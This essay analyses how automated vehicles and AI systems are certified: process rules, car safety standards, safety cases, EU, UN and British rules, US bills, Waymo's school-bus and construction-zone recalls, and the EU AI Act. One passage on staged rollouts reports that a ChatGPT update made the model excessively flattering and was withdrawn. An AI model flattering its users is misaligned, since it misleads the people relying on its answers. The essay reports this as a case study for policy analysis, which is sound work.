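Automated driving only partly fits the conditions for a process rule. Companies use different sensors and change their software often, so there is good reason not to prescribe the technology. But a regulator can measure the injury rate of a large fleet quite well. Process rules are more useful before a first release, and for disasters too rare to show up in that rate.

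After Uber's fatal crash in Arizona in 2018, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the company's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. An auditor could have discovered both facts before the crash.

Some process rules are much stricter than others. Massachusetts makes large users of toxic chemicals write a plan for using less, but does not make them follow it. The federal rule on chemical accidents, adopted in 1992 after the Bhopal disaster in India, requires firms to carry out their safety procedures, certify them every year and audit compliance every three years.

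Planning can help even when nobody enforces the plan. A firm may never look for a cheaper, cleaner method because it expects the search to cost more than it would save. If the law requires it to search, it will adopt any method it finds that pays for itself. But it has no financial reason to adopt a measure that costs money and protects only other people, so a rule meant to protect pedestrians has to require firms to act as well as plan.

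### Three standards for cars

Carmakers have process standards of their own. ISO 26262, first published in 2011, deals with malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers list what could go wrong and give each hazard a score for severity (*S*, from 1 to 3), for how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter (*E*, from 1 to 4), and for how hard it would be for the driver to keep control (*C*, from 1 to 3). The standard converts these scores into a safety level using a table that follows a simple pattern:

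*S* + *E* + *C* = 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A.

Ordinary quality control is enough for lower totals. Level D requires the most rigorous work, including a target of fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. Nobody can measure such a low failure rate for software, so the standard specifies methods of design, review and testing instead.

The table assumes that somebody is driving. Suppose a fault makes a car speed up gently, which could kill someone (*S* = 3) on almost any trip (*E* = 4). A driver can easily brake, so *C* is 1, and the total of 8 gives level B. If nobody is driving, *C* becomes 3 and the same fault requires level D.

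A car can also be dangerous when every part works as designed. The sensors on Uber's test car were working, but its software had not been designed to allow for people crossing the road away from a pedestrian crossing. ISO 21448 covers such hazards, which come from the limits of sensors and software, gaps in the requirements, or foreseeable misuse. It sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. The engineers then try to make the known hazards safe and discover the unknown ones.

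It is hard to tell when to stop looking for unknown hazards, but a formula from statistics helps. If a company has recorded *N* unusual events and *n*₁ kinds of event have occurred exactly once, the chance that the next unusual event will be of a new kind is roughly

*n*₁ ÷ *N*.

If 100,000 events include 500 kinds seen only once, the estimated chance that the next event will be of a new kind is 0.5 percent. The estimate holds only if the cars keep driving in similar conditions, and it does not show whether the new kind of event will be harmless or deadly.

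UL 4600 was written specifically for automated vehicles. UL, an American product-safety organisation, published it in April 2020, and Philip Koopman led the drafting. The standard requires a company to produce a safety case and have it independently assessed, and it includes long lists of topics the case should cover. It does not specify how safe the car must be.

None of these standards fully deals with software that learns from data. Ullrich and colleagues found in 2024 that car standards paid less attention than general AI standards to training data and to the whole life of a system. The following month, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI in road vehicles that fills part of that gap.

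### A safety case for opening a door

A safety case starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. For example, a robotaxi passenger might open a door in front of a cyclist. A human driver might shout a warning, so the robotaxi company fits a system that detects cyclists and sounds an alarm. The company claims that opening doors will cause fewer than one collision with a cyclist per 100,000 stops. All the figures in this example are invented.

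| Supporting claim | Evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A cyclist is close behind at no more than 1 in 1,000 stops when a passenger reaches for the door | Logs of 200,000 stops | The logs are from winter, when fewer people cycle |
| The car detects at least 99 percent of these cyclists | 3,000 runs on a test track | No run used a fast electric bicycle |
| At least 95 percent of warned passengers wait | A trial with 400 volunteers | The volunteers were employees who knew the alarm |
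| At least 90 percent of cyclists avoid a door that opens in front of them | A staged trial with foam doors | The riders were alert adults in daylight |

The door opens in front of a cyclist if the car misses the cyclist, or if it sounds the alarm and the passenger ignores it. The collision rate per stop is therefore at most

0.001 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) × 0.1,

or about one in 168,000, which meets the target. But if 20 percent of ordinary customers ignore the alarm, the rate rises to one in 48,000 and the claim is false. Better detection would hardly help. Even if the car missed only one cyclist in 1,000, the original rate would fall only to one in 196,000, because most of the risk comes from passengers. A certifier who reads this case should therefore ask for a new trial with real customers before asking for more track tests.

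The company may also have left a hazard out of the table. For example, an alarm on the cycle-lane side might make some passengers get out on the other side, into moving traffic. A reviewer who only checked the evidence for each line would miss this, because every line could be correct and the design could still injure people.

Confidence that all the claims are true also falls as their number grows. If an assessor is 95 percent sure of each of the four claims, and the doubts about them are independent, the assessor can be only about 81 percent sure that all four are true. With 20 such claims, that falls to about 36 percent. A good case therefore leaves enough margin for its conclusion to hold even if one of the claims is wrong.

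### NHTSA's 2020 framework

In its request for comments on a safety framework, NHTSA (2020) separated engineering measures from process measures. Engineering measures are metrics, pass marks and test procedures for what the car does, which the agency grouped into four functions: sensing its surroundings, recognising what is there, planning a response and carrying it out. Process measures cover how a company finds, ranks and reduces risks while it designs and refines the car.

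NHTSA wanted process measures because a single test of a finished car can show little about whether it will stay reliable throughout its life or cope with rare situations. It also worried that a premature performance standard might measure the wrong thing and give people false confidence. It asked how it could use the safety standards ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600 in guidance or regulation.

Guidance on development processes would be much easier to issue than a binding standard, because federal law defines a safety standard as a minimum standard of vehicle performance. NHTSA takes this to require a clear threshold between vehicles that comply and those that do not. Whether a company's hazard analysis was thorough enough is a matter of judgement, so a requirement for thoroughness would be hard to enforce under the Sixth Circuit's definition of an objective test. NHTSA's current plan for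 competency tests concentrates on engineering measures, which fit the statute better.

### Europe, the United Nations and Britain

Under the European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, in force since 2022, authorities use both audits and tests to decide whether to approve fully automated vehicles. The authority audits the company's safety management system (its organisation and procedures for controlling risk) and reviews its safety analysis. It also has the car tested on a track and on roads, and checks that any simulations are credible. After approval, the company must report on how the vehicles perform. At first the regulation covered only small series of up to 1,500 cars of each type a year. The European Commission said in 2025 that it would relax this limit.

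The regulation gives one death in 10 million hours of operation as a possible criterion for allowing a system onto the market. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the American death rate for early 2026 comes to about three deaths in 10 million hours, so the European figure is roughly three times as strict. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a system meets it, from its driving record alone, would take about 30 million hours, or 900 million miles, without a death. No company can do that before release, so approval depends largely on audits, tests and argument.

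The United Nations has now taken a similar approach. Its vehicle-rules forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated vehicles on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). One version of the rules is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. The other, called a global technical regulation, also suits countries that use self-certification.

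The global version requires a safety management system, a safety case, monitoring after release, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, according to a summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Makers must also show that their virtual testing tools are credible, as UN News (2026) reports. The law firm Sidley says in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft relied on the safety case instead of a single measure of performance. According to a report on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told a meeting in March that both versions depend less on strict test methods and pass marks than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring.

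The company must provide evidence that its system poses no unreasonable risk. Because "unreasonable" has no numerical limit, two competent authorities could read the same safety case and disagree. The approach can cover many kinds of vehicle, but it depends heavily on the assessors' skill. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international federation of motoring clubs, welcomes the rules but describes them as a beginning and not definitive validation of the technology.

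In Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), the UN official responsible for the working group listed the United States among the markets that had endorsed the regulation. That endorsement does not bind American carmakers, because a country that votes for a global technical regulation agrees to put it through its own rule-making procedure and may still decide not to adopt it.

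Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is stricter than matching average drivers, but harder to measure. For each vehicle it authorises, the government also names a company responsible for how the vehicle drives. The company must be of good repute, financially sound and capable of doing the job. Withholding safety information or giving false information is a crime, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result.

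| | European Union | United Nations | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety benchmark | No unreasonable risk; one death in 10 million hours as a guide | No unreasonable risk | Careful and competent human drivers |
| Check on the company | Audit of its safety management | Audit of its safety management | Assessment of its fitness to take responsibility |
| Tests | Track, road and simulation | Track, road and simulation | Left to later regulations |
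| Status | In force since 2022 | Adopted in June 2026, effective January 2027 | Passed in May 2024; full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 |

### Bills in the US Congress

No federal law in the United States requires a safety case for automated vehicles, although two bills in the House of Representatives would. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would be the first federal statute devoted to the safety of these vehicles, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. An amended text from February, Bilirakis's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), would ban the sale of an automated driving system unless its maker had completed a safety case. The case would have to describe the hardware and software, the conditions in which the system works, the hazard analyses and the criteria the maker used to judge the system's performance.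 It would also have to explain how the system meets a list of competencies, such as responding to school buses and emergency vehicles.

Smart Cities Dive reported that an earlier draft would let makers certify their own safety cases. Under the February text, makers would give NHTSA a case only when the agency asked. They could also leave out their safety management, their procedure for checking software updates and their monitoring of cars in use, all of which Bilirakis makes optional. NHTSA would therefore get an argument about the product but might learn little about the organisation that wrote it. Making these parts optional is a mistake, because an outsider who cannot repeat all the tests has to judge whether the people who ran them were careful.

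A House subcommittee forwarded the bill on 10 February by 12 votes to 11, according to Congress Docket (2026), and it has gone no further. The other bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, has wider support but covers only commercial vehicles such as lorries and buses. The House transport committee approved it by 62 votes to 2 in May, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). The Act would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard under which manufacturers use a safety case to show that an automated vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver.

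That provision is part of a $580 billion transport bill, and most of the argument over the bill has little to do with automation. Congress has so far only extended the existing transport programmes to 11 December 2026, according to APTA's *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension* (2026). Campaigners want to abandon the bill, as Davis (2026) argues for the group Transportation for America in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*. The incoming senior Democrat on the committee is unenthusiastic about such calls, according to Wilson (2026) in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*.

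### Do process rules reduce harm?

The best evidence comes from pollution regulation. In the 1990s, 14 American states had laws that made factories plan how to reduce toxic chemicals. In a 2007 study, the environmental economist Lori Bennear used yearly data on about 31,000 factories to compare those in these states with those elsewhere. The planning laws reduced factories' toxic releases by roughly 30 percent, although the effect faded after about six years.

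Bennear's comparison group is valuable because pollution was falling in many places anyway. Massachusetts reported that toxic emissions fell by 87 percent between 1990 and 1999 under its planning law, but Coglianese and Lazer note that several nearby states without such laws also did better than the national average. Her study has weaknesses. It relied on factories' own reports of their releases, and it counted a pound of a mildly toxic chemical the same as a pound of a very toxic one. The fading effect is plausible because firms probably find the cheap improvements first.

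The evidence on food is encouraging but harder to interpret. After American meat plants adopted HACCP, the share of samples with salmonella fell by about 10 to 60 percent, depending on the product. Illnesses from seven major types of food-borne bacteria fell by 23 percent between 1996 and 2001. But the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) had also introduced performance standards limiting salmonella and *E. coli*, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from planning and how much from those limits. Travis Minor and Matt Parrett, two economists, later estimated that the HACCP rule for juice prevented several hundred illnesses a year.

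Many of the plans were poor. When the USDA examined 47 meat plants closely in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, and in 42 of those the hazard analysis was incomplete. Contamination had fallen anyway. Incomplete plans may still have helped, or the limits on bacteria may have caused most of the drop.

Damage claims for chemical accidents in the industry fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1997. Half of that period came before the 1992 rule, so the figure is weak evidence that the rule worked.

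Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, conclude that management-based strategies can work but are unlikely to be reliable enough to be the main means of protecting the environment. The same is probably true for car safety. No study appears to have measured whether following ISO 26262 or UL 4600 reduces crashes. Such a study would be difficult because most large carmakers use ISO 26262, which leaves few others for comparison.

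### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had most probably reached a very hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated for the British government and reported in 2009. The safety case had considered the compartment where the fire probably began, but rated the danger there as improbable. It treated fuel leaks as very rare, although the fleet had averaged about 40 a year. When BAE presented the work as finished in 2004, it had left more than 40 percent of the hazards open and more than 30 percent unclassified. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, supported the sign-off without reading BAE's reports.

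Haddon-Cave found that almost everyone involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and so treated the safety case as paperwork. The document did harm by reassuring people who might otherwise have looked for the fault themselves.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects more broadly that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She proposes that they try to show that it is dangerous instead. A regulator can build this in by giving a separate team the time and authority to challenge the company's safety case. The company can also state in advance what would refute the case. In the door example, the case fails if more than 5 percent of warned passengers open the door anyway, which the operator can check from the cars' records.

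Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases. He thought a careful one would have exposed the Nimrod's dangerous design, and he recommended making them shorter and easier to understand, with more input from the people who operate and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to call them "risk cases", to remind readers to look for danger. The failure of the Nimrod safety case is still a serious warning for automated driving, where a long record without a disaster could produce the same complacency.

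### Auditors and honest records

Under a process rule, the regulator also needs people who can tell a good plan from a bad one. The USDA had inspectors in every meat plant, but they could check only whether the staff followed the plan, not whether the plan was sound. Two of the USDA's largest offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. The Food and Drug Administration visited fish processors once a year and looked at a single product line, which about half the time was not running that day.

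Automated driving is easier to oversee in this respect. The chemical-accident rule covers more than 25,000 sites, whereas 66 companies had permits to test automated vehicles in California in 2020. Far fewer carry passengers without a driver, so a regulator could study each company thoroughly. Software developers also keep dated records of code changes and test results, so an auditor can reconstruct much of what happened between visits.

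Companies may still hide what they know. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a firm has little reason to record a hazard that inspectors are unlikely to notice, especially if it would be expensive to fix. Process rules rely on the firm knowing more than the regulator, so they are weakest when the firm doesn't share what it knows. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false report about its crash in San Francisco and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The report left out that the car had dragged the pedestrian. A process rule therefore needs protection for whistleblowers and penalties for false records.

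Hiring private auditors eases the shortage of inspectors but creates a conflict of interest if the company chooses and pays them. Esther Duflo and colleagues measured the effect in a two-year experiment on pollution audits at 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the existing system, each plant hired its own auditor. These auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the true figure was 59 percent.

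For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. Smoke is easier to measure than the quality of a hazard analysis, so repeat checks would be harder for safety cases. But a vehicle regulator could copy the rest of the scheme by charging every company a fee and choosing the auditors itself.

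## What is a certificate worth after the software changes?

An auditor or tester examines a system as it is on a particular date. Within weeks, the company may install new software, send its cars to another city or allow them on faster roads. The certificate is still accurate for the old version in the old setting, but how well it applies to the new version or setting depends on what has changed.

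### Software, surroundings and use

The software changes when a developer releases a new version. The surroundings can change even if nobody modifies the car, for example when a city digs up a road or fast electric bicycles become common. The use changes when an operator starts using the same car for a different purpose.

*Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, by London and Danks, illustrates a change of use with a delivery truck. At first the truck runs only between an airport and a few depots. Its owner then sends it to any address in the city. Its sensors and code are the same, but it will drive on many more kinds of street. Likewise, a language model that drafts emails becomes riskier when a company lets it send them, even if the model itself is unchanged.

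Most such systems do not keep learning on their own while in use. A driverless car records data, engineers use the data to train and test a new version, and the company installs it across the fleet. The numbers inside a language model likewise stay fixed while people talk to it. A chatbot that remembers a user's name has usually stored a note, which the software adds to later conversations. Exceptions include advertising systems that retrain themselves every few hours. But a certifier of driving software can normally tie a certificate to a numbered version and find out when the number changes. Changes in surroundings and use are harder to notice, because the version number stays the same.

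### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's software has long included a feature that keeps its cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo had installed widely by mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new predictions triggered this feature at the wrong time. A car would stop or slow down for a school bus, calculate that it might be in the way, and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

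In the first known case, on 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles (8 km) an hour and then passed a school bus. Waymo found this case through its own monitoring. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car going round a stopped bus while children were getting off (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026). The Atlanta case led the Austin school district to check video from its own buses. Its drivers had reported nothing (FOX 7 Austin, *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*).

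In October, Waymo's engineers found out why its cars were passing buses more often. On 30 October the company decided to correct the problem without waiting for its next regular release. Between 5 and 17 November it installed an update that prioritises waiting for the bus over keeping out of its way.

In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter of 20 November, Austin ISD's lawyers counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five happened after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place. In one of them, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Some of the five cars may not have had the correction yet, since Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving in Austin for about eight hours a day, around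 the start and end of school.

Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. Waymo announced a recall on 5 December but refused to suspend service because it considered its corrections sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. It therefore changed nothing in the cars, but it put the defect on record and gave NHTSA a stated remedy to check.

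Austin had counted 24 violations by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. That is five more in roughly five weeks of school, excluding holidays. At the earlier rate, the district would have expected seven or eight, but five or fewer would still occur by chance about one time in four. Austin's count is therefore weak evidence that the correction helped.

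At least one of the later cases had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus on an Austin street and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, adds that five other vehicles passed the bus. A certificate that covered only the software would have missed this failure, because the system also relied on the remote assistant.

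On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 vehicles to examine whether Waymo's correction was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after Waymo said the correction was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The correction may still have reduced the rate of violations, because the affected release was in wide use for only about two months beforehand, and NHTSA could collect incidents for much longer afterwards. Outsiders can't calculate the rate because the agency is keeping the total confidential. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, which is encouraging, but that period includes the summer holidays, and police or schools do not cite every violation. NHTSA has not yet established why violations continued after the correction.

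### Construction zones and floods

Other faults become apparent without a new release. Waymo began offering freeway trips to the public in November 2025, and in spring 2026 its cars drove into freeway construction zones. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which cars drove past signs marking a ramp as closed. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received information about planned closures and responded to them.

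Waymo's first remedy dealt with planned closures in Phoenix, but a month later a related weakness appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area. On 18 May, seven cars there drove between cones into closed lanes. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given more weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles, and updated them between 16 and 29 June. Freeway trips resumed from 25 June.

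On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit, slowed down and drove in anyway. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to bar its cars from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles. The restrictions reduced the risk at once, before anyone had corrected the software. Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May.

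### What companies must report

Since 2021, NHTSA has ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The June 2025 version applies if the system was engaged within 30 seconds of the crash. Companies must report a crash within five days if it kills somebody, sends somebody to hospital, involves a pedestrian or cyclist, or sets off an airbag. They report lesser crashes monthly if the damage exceeds $1,000.

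The order works for the events it covers. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The company's mandatory report prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 28 January, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026).

The order doesn't cover driving errors that end without a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus. In October 2025, NHTSA knew of a single case involving Waymo, and had to infer from it and the roughly two million miles Waymo's cars were driving each week that there had likely been earlier ones. Waymo already had a record of at least one earlier case. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep the software version in a crash report confidential, which makes it hard for outsiders to connect a rise in crashes with a particular release.

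The new United Nations rules on automated driving go further. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the draft required makers to report "critical and significant occurrences". That wording could cover near misses, depending on how authorities define "significant". If American companies also had to report driving errors, each report should give the software version, so that investigators could link a new error to a particular release.

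### Rules on updates

An American maker that changes a car's software after delivery does not have to certify the car again. In practice the maker decides whether an update is safe, and NHTSA looks at the result if something goes wrong.

Most countries that use type approval apply UN Regulation 156 to software updates. It came into force in January 2021, according to the legal database Lexploria. The maker must first have a system for managing updates, which the approval authority assesses and certifies for at most three years, as Intecs Solutions (2021) explains. For each update, the maker must then work out whether the change affects anything the authority approved and, if it does, apply for an extension of the approval or a new one. An identification number shows which software belongs to which approval, according to the software company itemis' *UNECE R156*. The rule covers both updates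 that a garage installs by cable and wireless ones.

Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, pointed out that type approval covers a model, while each country has its own rules for cars already registered there. Those national rules also had to allow updates that affect the approval, or a maker might be able to improve new cars but not those it had already sold.

Regulation 156 is a process rule, and its weakness is that the maker classifies its own updates. The school-bus flaw shows how hard it can be to classify an update correctly. The feature that made the cars drive on was old, and Waymo had changed only the predictions that fed into it. An engineer asked whether the August release changed how the cars treat school buses could have answered no in good faith. A rule that requires re-certification only after a "substantial" change has the same problem, because the size of a code change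 doesn't reliably predict its effect on driving.

The UN's new regulation on automated driving, number 185, does not appear to settle which software changes require recertification. A May 2026 list of follow-up work, published by GlobalAutoRegs, includes "system updates and thresholds".

American law on medical devices offers a partial solution. Since 2022, a maker applying to sell a device has been able to include a plan that describes future changes and how it will test them. If the Food and Drug Administration accepts the plan, changes that follow it need no new application. A carmaker could similarly agree in advance that every release must pass a fixed set of tests, whatever part of the code it alters. The regulator would then judge an update by how the car behaves instead of by the maker's description of the change.

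### Staged approval and dynamic certification

London and Danks, two philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed in 2018 that regulators should approve automated vehicles in stages, as they approve drugs. A developer first looks for failures in simulation and on closed tracks. It then tests the vehicle on real roads under close monitoring, starting in easy conditions and moving to harder ones. This stage ends when both the developer and the agency believe the vehicle can operate independently in its intended setting. In the last stage, trained engineers supervise at first and log every intervention, and the developer measures the vehicle's reliability.

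The approval covers what London and Danks call an ensemble, meaning the hardware, the software, and the conditions and tasks the developer intends them for. A change to any part requires a new evaluation, so the delivery truck would need one before leaving its fixed routes. This is the proposal's main advantage over Regulation 156, which deals only with software.

The comparison with drugs is weaker after approval. A pill keeps the same formula for decades, so a trial that took five years remains useful. Driving software may change several times a year, and if every release needed a new trial, the developer would often replace the version being tested before its trial ended. London and Danks allow for repeated testing after adjustments, but their condition for retesting, taken literally, would require a review after even a trivial correction.

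Danks later developed a more flexible version, called dynamic certification, with Georgios Bakirtzis and others. The certifier keeps a list of permitted combinations of use and setting, and revises it as evidence comes in. A robotaxi might start with permission for city streets by day in dry weather, gain permission for rain after performing well over a winter, and lose permission for freeways after driving into a construction zone. New evidence triggers a review even if the software is unchanged, so the certifier can respond to new surroundings. But the certifier needs a steady supply of honestly reported data, which American crash reports would not have provided in the school-bus case.

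### Revising the standard after each crash

*The Road to Optimal Safety* (Fodouop, 2023) proposes changing the standard instead of the certificate. Automated cars record what their sensors detect and what the software does, and developers replay those records in simulators. Fodouop wants NHTSA to do such replays after each crash and adjust its safety standards based on what it learns. He criticises the 2021 reporting order because it had makers describe crashes in a text box on a form, although a car can record a terabyte of data in less than an hour.

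Learning from every crash would benefit all makers, including those whose cars have not yet had that kind of crash. Fodouop recognises that standards can be too strict as well as too lax, since an overly strict one may keep safer cars off the road. But his plan would need much faster rule-making than NHTSA managed with adaptive headlights. New standards also apply to new cars, so a revised standard would not automatically apply to cars already on the road.

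Waiting for a crash before revising standards also means acting late. Fodouop warns that NHTSA could become a "tombstone agency", a nickname critics gave the FAA for acting only after people had died. NHTSA could avoid waiting for deaths by revising standards after minor crashes, but this would still miss problems like the school-bus violations, which caused no crash. It would also have to avoid writing rules that fit the last accident too closely.

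The table compares how each approach would have treated Waymo's August 2025 release.

| Approach | What triggers a review | Who decides | Effect on the August 2025 release |
|---|---|---|---|
| American self-certification | Signs of a defect | The maker, then NHTSA | No review before installation |
| UN Regulation 156 | An update that affects the approval | The maker classifies it; the authority reviews it | Review only if Waymo had recognised the effect |
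| Plan agreed in advance | A change outside the plan | The regulator | A fixed set of tests, which might include school buses |
| Staged approval | Any change to software, hardware or use | The developer and the agency | New tests before wide use |
| Dynamic certification | New evidence about a use or setting | The certifier | Possible limits once violations became known |
| Crash-adaptive regulation | A crash | NHTSA | None, because no crash occurred |

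### The cost of a review

Reviews also delay good updates. Suppose that an update would prevent *s* harmful events a week and that a review takes *w* weeks. The review does more good than harm only if

*p* × *c* × *h* × *D* > *s* × *w*,

where *p* is the chance that the update contains a serious flaw, *c* is the chance that the reviewer finds it, *h* is the number of harmful events a week that the flaw would cause, and *D* is the number of weeks it would otherwise remain in use.

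The school-bus flaw led to about 1.5 violations a week in Austin for about nine weeks, or some 13 in all. If one release in 20 has a flaw like this and a reviewer finds half of them, reviewing a release prevents a third of a violation on average. Delaying the November correction for an eight-week review could have allowed up to 12 more violations. For flaws of this type, a slow review of every update would probably do more harm than good.

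The result is different for a flaw that could make a whole fleet fail together. Suppose that one release in 1,000 contains a flaw that would kill 100 people, and that a reviewer again finds half of these flaws. Each review then saves 0.05 lives on average. A fleet the size of Waymo's in early 2026 would have about two deaths a year at the human rate, so delaying an update that made the cars 1 percent safer by eight weeks would lead to about 0.003 extra deaths. These probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the example shows why a regulator should concentrate on changes that could affect many cars at once, such as those to remote assistance or to the way cars respond when they lose their phone connection.

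Companies can limit the damage from a bad update by installing it on a few cars first. This is much less good at finding rare flaws. If a fraction *f* of the cars run the new version for *t* weeks, and the whole fleet would have λ failures a week, the chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − e^(−λ*ft*).

If a software update would cause 1.5 failures a week across the whole fleet, a four-week trial on 5 percent of the cars has a 26 percent chance of revealing at least one. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take half of the cars for four weeks. Waymo's August release took about four weeks to reach wide use, and the first known failure came only afterwards. OpenAI had a similar experience in April 2025. An update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering had looked good in a trial with a small share of users, but the company withdrew it within days of releasing it to everyone.

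Replaying old situations is quicker. Waymo's cars failed at about one stopped school bus in 700, by the rough estimate given earlier. If the company ran each new release through 3,000 recorded encounters with stopped buses, it would have a 99 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, provided the simulation was accurate. Computers could do this overnight. A regulator could require such a replay for every release, choose some of the recordings itself, and add new ones whenever a fleet fails in an unfamiliar way.

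A regulator could also treat restrictions and expansions differently. A company should be free to take its cars off freeways or flooded roads immediately, as Waymo did, but it can wait for a review before adding freeways or a new city. Restrictions have drawbacks too. If Waymo had stopped driving in Austin for eight hours a day, many of its passengers would have travelled with human drivers, who have more injury crashes. Keeping the cars off streets with scheduled bus stops during those hours would have protected the children while moving fewer passengers to human drivers.

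## What do AI laws certify, and how far does the car comparison carry?

Most rules written specifically for AI date from 2024 or later, and few lead to a certificate. The European Union's AI Act will require one for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring. The main rules for the most powerful general-purpose models make developers write down how they manage risks and report to the public or a regulator, but they don't require anyone to certify that a model is safe.

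| Rule | What it examines | Who vouches | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: hiring, credit, education and most other listed uses | Mostly process, with some design requirements | The maker | A certificate, from December 2027 |
| EU AI Act: face recognition and other biometric uses | The same | An outside body, or the maker if it follows official standards | A certificate, from December 2027 |
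| EU AI Act: safety parts of products such as medical devices | The same, plus the product's own rules | Whoever certifies the product | A certificate, from August 2028 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Process, including tests of the model | The developer | Reports to the European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | Process | The developer | Public documents and incident reports |
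| New York's RAISE Act | Process | The developer | Public documents and incident reports, from January 2027 |
| Paris Call | Some outside testing | The signatories | A voluntary promise |

The AI Act's design requirements include automatic logs and a way for a person to overrule the system. None of these rules sets a numerical limit on harm in use, comparable to a maximum number of injuries per million miles.

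### Self-assessment and outside assessment in the EU

The AI Act became law in 2024. According to the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, the law bans a few practices and classes other uses as high-risk, including exam scoring, credit scoring and software that sorts job applications. Before selling a high-risk system, the maker must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

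The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out who checks high-risk AI systems. The Act lists eight groups of high-risk uses, and makers assess their own systems for seven of them. For the eighth, biometrics, which includes recognising people's faces or emotions, the maker needs an outside assessor unless it has fully applied official European standards. These assessors, called notified bodies, are mostly private testing firms that a national authority has approved.

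Outside assessment may therefore become rarer as standards appear. The Commission asked Europe's standards organisations for them in May 2023, and the organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date, reports that the first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026 and that the rest were still unfinished that month.

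A notified body can examine an AI system in depth. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it assesses the maker's quality management and technical documents, and it can have full access to the training data where relevant. If the maker's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it must run its own. It may examine the trained model, including its parameters, only after all other reasonable means of checking compliance have failed. It later audits the maker periodically, and the maker must tell it about any change that could affect compliance.

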